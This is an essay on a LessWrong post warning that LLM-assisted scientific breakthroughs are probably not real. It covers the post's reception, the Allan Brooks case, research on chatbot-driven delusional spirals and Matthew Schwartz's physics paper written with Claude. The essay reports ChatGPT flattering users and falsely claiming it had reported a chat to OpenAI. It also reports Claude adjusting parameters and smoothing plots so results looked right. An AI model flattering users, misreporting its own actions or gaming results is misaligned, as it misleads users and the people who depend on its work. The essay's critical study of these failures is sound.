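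Steiner's own standard is that the author should know the state of the art and have done the hard work of making the idea useful to other scientists. Someone who claims to advance particle physics, for example, should know the standard model (the field's established theory) and the mathematics needed to use it, or at least be a few steps away from learning what they lack. Making an idea useful usually means stating it precisely, comparing it quantitatively with the best existing theory on existing data, and perhaps proposing an experiment for which the two predict different results.

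eggsyntax agreed with most of this and called the balance in the post "really imperfect". They had kept the essay short so that the people who needed it would read it. They also feared that if they wrote that a hypothesis or an experiment isn't always necessary, readers who had been fooled would assume that their own ideas were among the exceptions. They asked for suggestions on how to avoid discouraging valid work without providing such an escape hatch. When another reader pointed out how close the step was to Karl Popper's philosophy, in which a scientific theory has to make predictions that could prove false, eggsyntax replied that Popper may be unfashionable among philosophers but that working scientists mostly behave as he described.

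Steiner is right about science in general, and the post would be more accurate if it presented Step 2 as a way to earn a stranger's attention. But eggsyntax's worry about an escape hatch applies much less to Steiner's standard than to a bare list of exceptions. Comparing a theory with published data is about as demanding as a small experiment, and a theory with no definite content fails both tests. The comparison is weaker if the author saw the data while building the theory, because the author may have fitted the theory to the data. Setting part of the data aside and predicting it before looking would reduce that risk.

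Another commenter argued that Step 2 is too strict, because physics departments give doctorates to theorists whose ideas make no falsifiable predictions. The commenter also found it too lax, and borrowed an example from Larry McEnerney, who gives talks on scientific writing: "There are 20 people in this classroom" is new to the literature, easy to falsify and worthless. The commenter said a contribution also has to address a problem that people in some field want solved, and that many posts in LessWrong's rejected-posts log don't try to show that they do. A reader who reviews conference papers agreed, and often sees submissions that are correct but uninteresting. The first commenter would therefore ask an LLM which field considers the problem useful, who its experts are and what each would say.

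eggsyntax replied that importance was out of scope, because people can assess validity and novelty fairly objectively while importance is fuzzier. For the purpose of catching work that isn't science at all, this seems right. A theory that adds quantities in incompatible units is wrong however important its subject. It is less convincing for Step 3, where the author has to say in one sentence why the result matters and busy strangers decide on that basis whether to read on. Importance can also be a matter of who is judging. One reader remembered professors in an educational technology lab who studied online schools with enthusiasm until Britain's Open University moved into the area, and then began to look for reasons why its work wasn't interesting.

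### A reader who recognised their own project

In 2026 a reader commented that they had felt "crushed and humiliated" when they came across the post the year before, in the middle of a project that matched its warning signs eerily well. They had already wondered whether the AI was stringing them along, but hadn't known this happened to enough people to need a warning. Their project was a theory in the style of early cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, and the AI had only helped to organise the reasoning. So they half-convinced themselves that the post didn't apply and kept working, now with a constant sense of dread, though they didn't blame the post for it.

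They wrote to experts, who never answered. They didn't want to put the ideas online in case the ideas were good. They eventually decided to write a paper for peer review, because reviewers would be obliged to make a good-faith attempt to evaluate it.

The reader supported Steiner with the example of Darwin, whose theory was immediately valuable because it explained so much that naturalists had already observed. They accepted that such cases are rare and shared eggsyntax's reluctance to advertise the exceptions, since the people who most need the warning are the least receptive to it. But they warned of a real risk that people with sensible ideas will abandon those ideas.

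It's unclear from their account whether the theory was any good, so the post may have nearly stopped a sound idea or failed to stop an unsound one. Either way, the case shows a weakness in the check. Step 2 offers little help with theoretical work that spans several fields, and Step 3 offers none to an author who is afraid to publish. Peer review was a reasonable alternative, but it may not provide the careful reading the reader hoped for. *LLMs and the work of science* (Bresnahan, 2026) discusses an essay by Anna Wexler about journals that now receive fluent manuscripts whose prose can hide weak reasoning. Their reviewers are overwhelmed, and some use AI to help with their assessments.

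### Reception

By June 2026 the post had 148 points and 41 comments, the third-highest score among ten posts listed on eggsyntax's LessWrong page. It also has an audio edition, but the podcast that produced it narrates every LessWrong post that reaches 125 points, so this isn't separate evidence of approval. Two later LessWrong posts, *AI Craziness Notes* and *LW Psychosis*, linked to it within two months. LessWrong reviews older posts each year. It announced its review of 2024 posts on 1 December 2025, so posts from 2025 should come up for review in December 2026.

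The score mostly reflects the opinions of regular LessWrong users, who were not the people eggsyntax was trying to reach. The post itself at first told people to "remember the litany", an allusion that regulars would recognise. One reader said it would sound to outsiders like a foreign priest giving orders, and eggsyntax removed it.

The harshest comment was "pretty useless", from a reader who thought Step 2 would reject most real progress in knowledge. Another reader liked the piece but doubted that its audience existed, arguing that anyone skilled enough to do meaningful new research with an LLM would notice when the theory was made up. This reader also worried that people who came for advice would find criticism of it underneath. eggsyntax replied that the first view was too strong and that real breakthroughs could not be ruled out in advance, citing studies in which human judges who didn't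 know the source rated LLMs' ideas as highly as people's or higher. eggsyntax had also posted a link on Reddit, but readers there had to go to LessWrong for the text.

In a note, eggsyntax answered people who mocked any use of LLMs in science and pointed out that scientists were already using LLMs in 2025 to brainstorm, design experiments, and outline and format papers. The note is probably a later addition, since the outline of the audio edition doesn't include it. Bresnahan took much the same position in November 2026, arguing that whether researchers used an LLM reveals very little about whether their work is good. Bresnahan would rather know what they tested, whether the evidence supports their conclusions, whether others can reproduce the work, and whether the authors understand it and take responsibility for it.

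## What later evidence shows about flattery and about real discoveries

### The Brooks case

Eggsyntax pointed readers to the delusional spiral of Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Cobourg, Ontario, with no history of mental illness. According to *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026), it began on 6 May 2025, when Brooks watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son and later asked ChatGPT about it. He remarked that mathematics seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world. The chatbot called this incredibly insightful, and within 36 messages it was ranking his thoughts with those of the most advanced thinkers in physics.

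The idea grew into "chronoarithmics", a theory in which numbers change over time. ChatGPT suggested trying it on the knapsack problem (finding the most valuable set of items that a bag can hold) and guided Brooks through running code he couldn't understand. It then told him that the theory had broken modern encryption and that he should warn the authorities. On 15 May he wrote to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and cryptographers across North America. One expert sent him puzzles to crack with the theory, then stopped replying.

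Brooks doubted the theory throughout. Futurism counted more than 50 requests to ChatGPT for an honest opinion. When he asked early on whether he sounded delusional, ChatGPT answered, "Not even remotely crazy". When he pointed out that he hadn't finished high school, it brought up Leonardo da Vinci. On 13 May he asked whether it was all a role-playing loop, and ChatGPT assured him that the discovery was real and felt like a dream only because it was so new. When his brother suspected mania, ChatGPT wrote Brooks an explanation of why he did not have delusions of grandeur.

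He also consulted Google's Gemini twice. The first time, it replied that if the theory worked, he would be a modern Einstein. The same could be said of almost any grand theory, whether or not it works, but someone hoping for good news can easily miss the "if". Brooks later realised that his earlier questions had been leading, and on 24 May he opened a new chat, described the claim as a hypothetical and asked how likely it was to be wrong. Gemini put the chance of a real discovery near 0% and explained that the other chatbot was probably mirroring its user's excitement.

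Brooks had more or less invented Step 1 of eggsyntax's check, and it worked. His case isn't a clean test of the wording of Step 1, though, because dozens of researchers had already ignored his messages and he was readier to hear bad news. He also took the criticism back to ChatGPT, which eggsyntax later advised against, and it produced defences of the theory. But Brooks gave each defence to Gemini to answer, and after half an hour he no longer believed any of the theory.

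ChatGPT then apologised at length and told Brooks that it had reported the conversation to OpenAI for human review, which it had no means of doing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who read the full exchange of more than a million words, found the claim so convincing that he asked OpenAI whether it had added the feature (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*). The apology was no better evidence than the praise had been, since both followed the user's mood. Adler also ran OpenAI's own detection tools on one conversation of more than 200 messages. They classed 86% of the chatbot's messages as unwavering agreement and 91% as flattery about how special Brooks was.

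Brooks sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2025, alleging defective design, failure to warn, negligence and unfair competition. His lawyers' page, Tech Justice Law's *Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, reports an episode of 21 days and more than 300 hours (Milton's dates give about 19 days). Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the suit among those coordinated on 3 February 2026. The judge paused all of them until the court system assigned a trial judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). A month later OpenAI had not yet filed a defence. It told Nolan that the chats involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the product responds to people in distress.

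### Chat logs from 19 users

One man's transcript can't show whether other people's chatbots behaved the same way. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. Nine of the 19 people's logs included new pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light, so about half the sample resembles the people eggsyntax was writing for.

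The researchers defined 28 kinds of message and had a Gemini model label the whole collection. On a sample of 560 messages, its labels matched the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. The chatbot attributed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5% of its messages. It told one user that an insight was the kind of thing that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". In 3.6% of messages, it told users that other people admired them or soon would.

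The paper also has a broader figure for sycophancy, which it puts at more than 70% of chatbot messages in one passage and more than 80% in another. This figure is less useful than the one for grand significance because it includes messages that merely restate what the user said, which a good tutor also does.

Conversations also tended to continue longer after messages that attributed grand significance. Praise may keep people talking, but excited users may also attract more praise and write more. The logs aren't enough to separate these two explanations.

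These numbers don't measure how common delusional spirals are, because Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. They also had no comparison group of people who discussed theories with a chatbot and came to no harm, so we can't tell whether 37.5% is unusual. Many participants came through the Human Line Project, a support group where Brooks now works, and the researchers thank him for putting them in touch with participants, so the study is not fully independent of his case. A support group also tends to miss people who still believe in their discovery and people who quickly lost interest.

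According to Santa Clara University, OpenAI has published an estimate that about 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be around 560,000 people. But the estimate includes people who were already ill before they used ChatGPT, and it leaves out people who have mistaken beliefs about physics but aren't ill. Adler has warned that AI companies are more inclined to publish findings that make them look good.

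### False beliefs and illness

A psychiatric case report comes closer to showing that a chatbot can contribute to illness in someone with no history of it. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Klaus Munkholm and Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties who began using ChatGPT heavily while writing his master's thesis. Neither he nor his family had any history of mental illness, and doctors found no physical illness or drug use. Over eight weeks he became convinced that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs. He contacted several politicians and eventually entered a psychiatric ward. Seven months after leaving it, he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

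The paper presents the case as support for the view that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. The case does make pre-existing illness a less satisfactory explanation. But mania often first appears in early adulthood and can cause sleepless enthusiasm and grand plans, so the man's heavy use of ChatGPT may have been partly an early symptom. A single case also can't show what would have happened without the chatbot.

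People can become too confident in a false theory without being ill. Suppose someone gives their idea a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. They assume that a chatbot approves 90% of good ideas and 50% of bad ones, so they multiply the odds by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, each time it approves. After 12 approvals (Brooks asked more than 50 times), they have multiplied the odds by about 1,157 and now think the idea is more likely right than wrong. If the chatbot approves nearly everything, they have learned almost nothing. They did the arithmetic correctly, but they misjudged how often the chatbot approves bad ideas and counted one opinion 12 times.

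Moore and colleagues point to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), in which Kartik Chandra and others simulate this kind of process. In the simulation, sycophantic chatbots caused delusional spiraling even in ideal Bayesians, who update their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. A simulation can show that good reasoning isn't complete protection, but it can't show how often real people are misled this way.

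Brooks kept asking "am I crazy?", but that was a poor test of his theory because sane people often hold false theories. A chatbot can be right that someone is sane even when their mathematics is wrong. People who feel entirely well therefore have as much reason to do the check as anyone else.

In the cases where Milton describes how the belief ended, it often ended when somebody looked at the work itself. Joe Alary, another member of Brooks's support group, spent five months and more than $25,000 on an AI companion that had persuaded him he was close to a unified theory of physics. He then hired programmers, who opened his files and found meaningless fragments of code, with each day's work saved over the previous day's.

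### What LessWrong received in 2026

About eight months after the July 2025 count that prompted the warning, Raemon reported that LessWrong was getting far fewer posts about awakened chatbots. They had been replaced by posts that were harder to judge. A typical author had spent months with ChatGPT on machine-learning experiments, such as removing parts of a model to see how its behaviour changed. The author often admitted to having no expertise in the field, mentioned a degree in another one, and described a good-faith effort to check that the work made sense. The posts sounded plausible at a glance, and the moderators disagreed about whether the research in a couple of them was legitimate.

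Nobody has established why the awakening stories declined. Part of the reason may be that OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a model designed to flatter less, but chatbots may also have begun sending people elsewhere. Raemon later noticed another kind of submission, from users whose chatbot had told them it urgently needed to speak to its creators. Raemon thought this was still role-play, but found these users less carried away than the earlier ones and more worried about doing the right thing.

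eggsyntax's check is harder to apply to the machine-learning posts because the people who wrote them have, in a sense, already done Step 2 by running an experiment and getting results. According to Raemon, they usually lacked a reason why the experiment should be interesting. eggsyntax left importance out of scope because it is harder to assess than validity or novelty. The commenter who objected to this now looks more right than they did in 2025, because a chatbot can help an amateur run a competent experiment on an unimportant question.

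In March 2026, *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* announced new rules on machine-written text. Under the old policy, people were supposed to spend at least a minute on every 50 words of AI-assisted text and avoid the typical style of a chatbot. In practice, this amounted to a ban that moderators enforced fairly consistently on new users and erratically on everyone else. Under the new policy, authors must put LLM output in visibly labelled blocks, including their own writing if an LLM has substantially revised it. Software now rejects posts that score too high on an LLM detector, for established users as well as new ones, and the moderators said they would lower the threshold. A new user's post is still unlikely to be approved if it consists mostly of labelled blocks.

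The moderators' main reason was that readers treat a sentence as testimony from someone who believes it and can defend it. Neel Nanda, who dictates his drafts and has Gemini tidy them, worried that he would have to label several of his popular posts. The moderators told him those posts were fine. But when he suggested letting authors declare that they stood by a text, one moderator answered that people are surprisingly bad at judging whether they do, and that respected users had made this mistake too.

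The policy applies to wording. It explicitly allows facts and arguments that an LLM helped to find, as long as a person writes them up, so a false theory in the author's own prose passes the detector. Someone following Step 3 of eggsyntax's advice now has to write the public summary themselves if they want people on LessWrong to read it. This requirement is useful because an author who can't explain the result without the chatbot probably doesn't understand it well enough to know whether it is true.

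### A real result and how a physicist checked it

LLMs do produce real science. Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physics professor, supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation that led to a research paper in two weeks. He would have expected it to take a year. The calculation involved the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the debris from collisions between electrons and positrons. The task was to correct the prediction at a point in the C-parameter's distribution where the usual approximations break down. Schwartz deliberately chose a problem that suited a second-year graduate student and that he was confident he could solve himself.

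He first asked the leading models to write the whole paper from one prompt, and they all failed. He then split the work into 102 tasks and limited himself to written instructions, without editing files or pasting in his own calculations. By the end of the third day, Claude had produced a professional-looking 20-page draft with equations, references and plots in which theory matched simulation.

When Schwartz then read the paper carefully, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots agree instead of looking for the errors. In one plot, it had dropped a source of uncertainty that it judged too large and smoothed the curve to look nicer. The most serious error was in the formula on which the rest of the paper depended, which Claude had carried over from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz missed this error at first and needed hours to confirm it.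 Claude fixed the formula once he told it which part to derive again.

Schwartz had Claude run the field's standard tests on the result, such as checking whether the new formula reduces to known results in simpler limits, and each test exposed more bugs. Schwartz had to name each test, but Claude could then do it in about five minutes. He also had GPT and Gemini check the detailed calculations. Agreement among all three models was a good sign, though he found a few places where they had all missed the same terms. Other physicists now use the paper, and a follow-up project is comparing its predictions with experimental data.

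An amateur using the same model could have had the same draft on the third day, with correct-looking mathematics, attractive plots and a false central formula. Claude would at some point have stopped finding mistakes when asked to look for them. Schwartz also noticed that if he pressed Claude hard on a question, it eventually gave the answer he seemed to want. He needed his expertise to know what to distrust. Models have improved a great deal since that experiment, so his list of faults is a poor guide to current models' mistakes, but someone still has to be able to tell when the work is right.

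In mathematics, a machine can do more of that job. Schwartz mentions FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two Google DeepMind systems that made new discoveries in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. Both generate programs that other software can score automatically, which weeds out bad ideas without relying on human judgment. AI systems have since solved some famous open problems, in some cases with proofs that a computer has checked line by line. The belief that LLMs can't make breakthroughs is therefore no longer a good reason to dismiss a claimed one.

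### Why real discoveries may not improve the odds

The successes above come from people who could check their results and did so before announcing them, so they don't show that "probably isn't real" is out of date. The title of eggsyntax's post is about claims that nobody competent has checked, and the share of those claims that are real rises only if true claims multiply faster than false ones. In the example from Step 1, 20 of 10,000 claimed breakthroughs were real. If better models tripled the real ones to 60 but also made it so easy to produce a theory that the false ones grew tenfold, the share would fall from 0.2% to 0.06%. If the false ones only doubled, it would rise to 0.3%. Nobody has the counts that would show which is happening.

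Better models also make false claims look more competent, which may matter more. Suppose a forum receives 1,000 research posts, of which 20 are sound. All the sound posts look competent, and so do 5% of the unsound ones. A few years later, the number of sound posts has doubled, but half of the unsound ones now look competent.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Sound posts | 20 of 1,000 | 40 of 1,000 |
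| Unsound posts that look competent | 49 | 480 |
| Sound share of all posts | 2% | 4% |
| Sound share of competent-looking posts | 29% | 8% |

These numbers are invented, but they fit what Raemon described. The pool as a whole has improved, but a post that looks good deserves much less trust than before. Authors make the same mistake as a hurried moderator when they judge their own work by how professional it looks.

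The same progress could also push the share up. If a model can find the gap in a proof, the author may drop the claim before anyone else sees it, and some amateurs will get real results they could not have reached alone. Fields with easy, strict checks should benefit first. Once a proof assistant has accepted a proof and someone has confirmed that the formal statement means what the author intended, the base rate for unchecked claims no longer applies to that proof.
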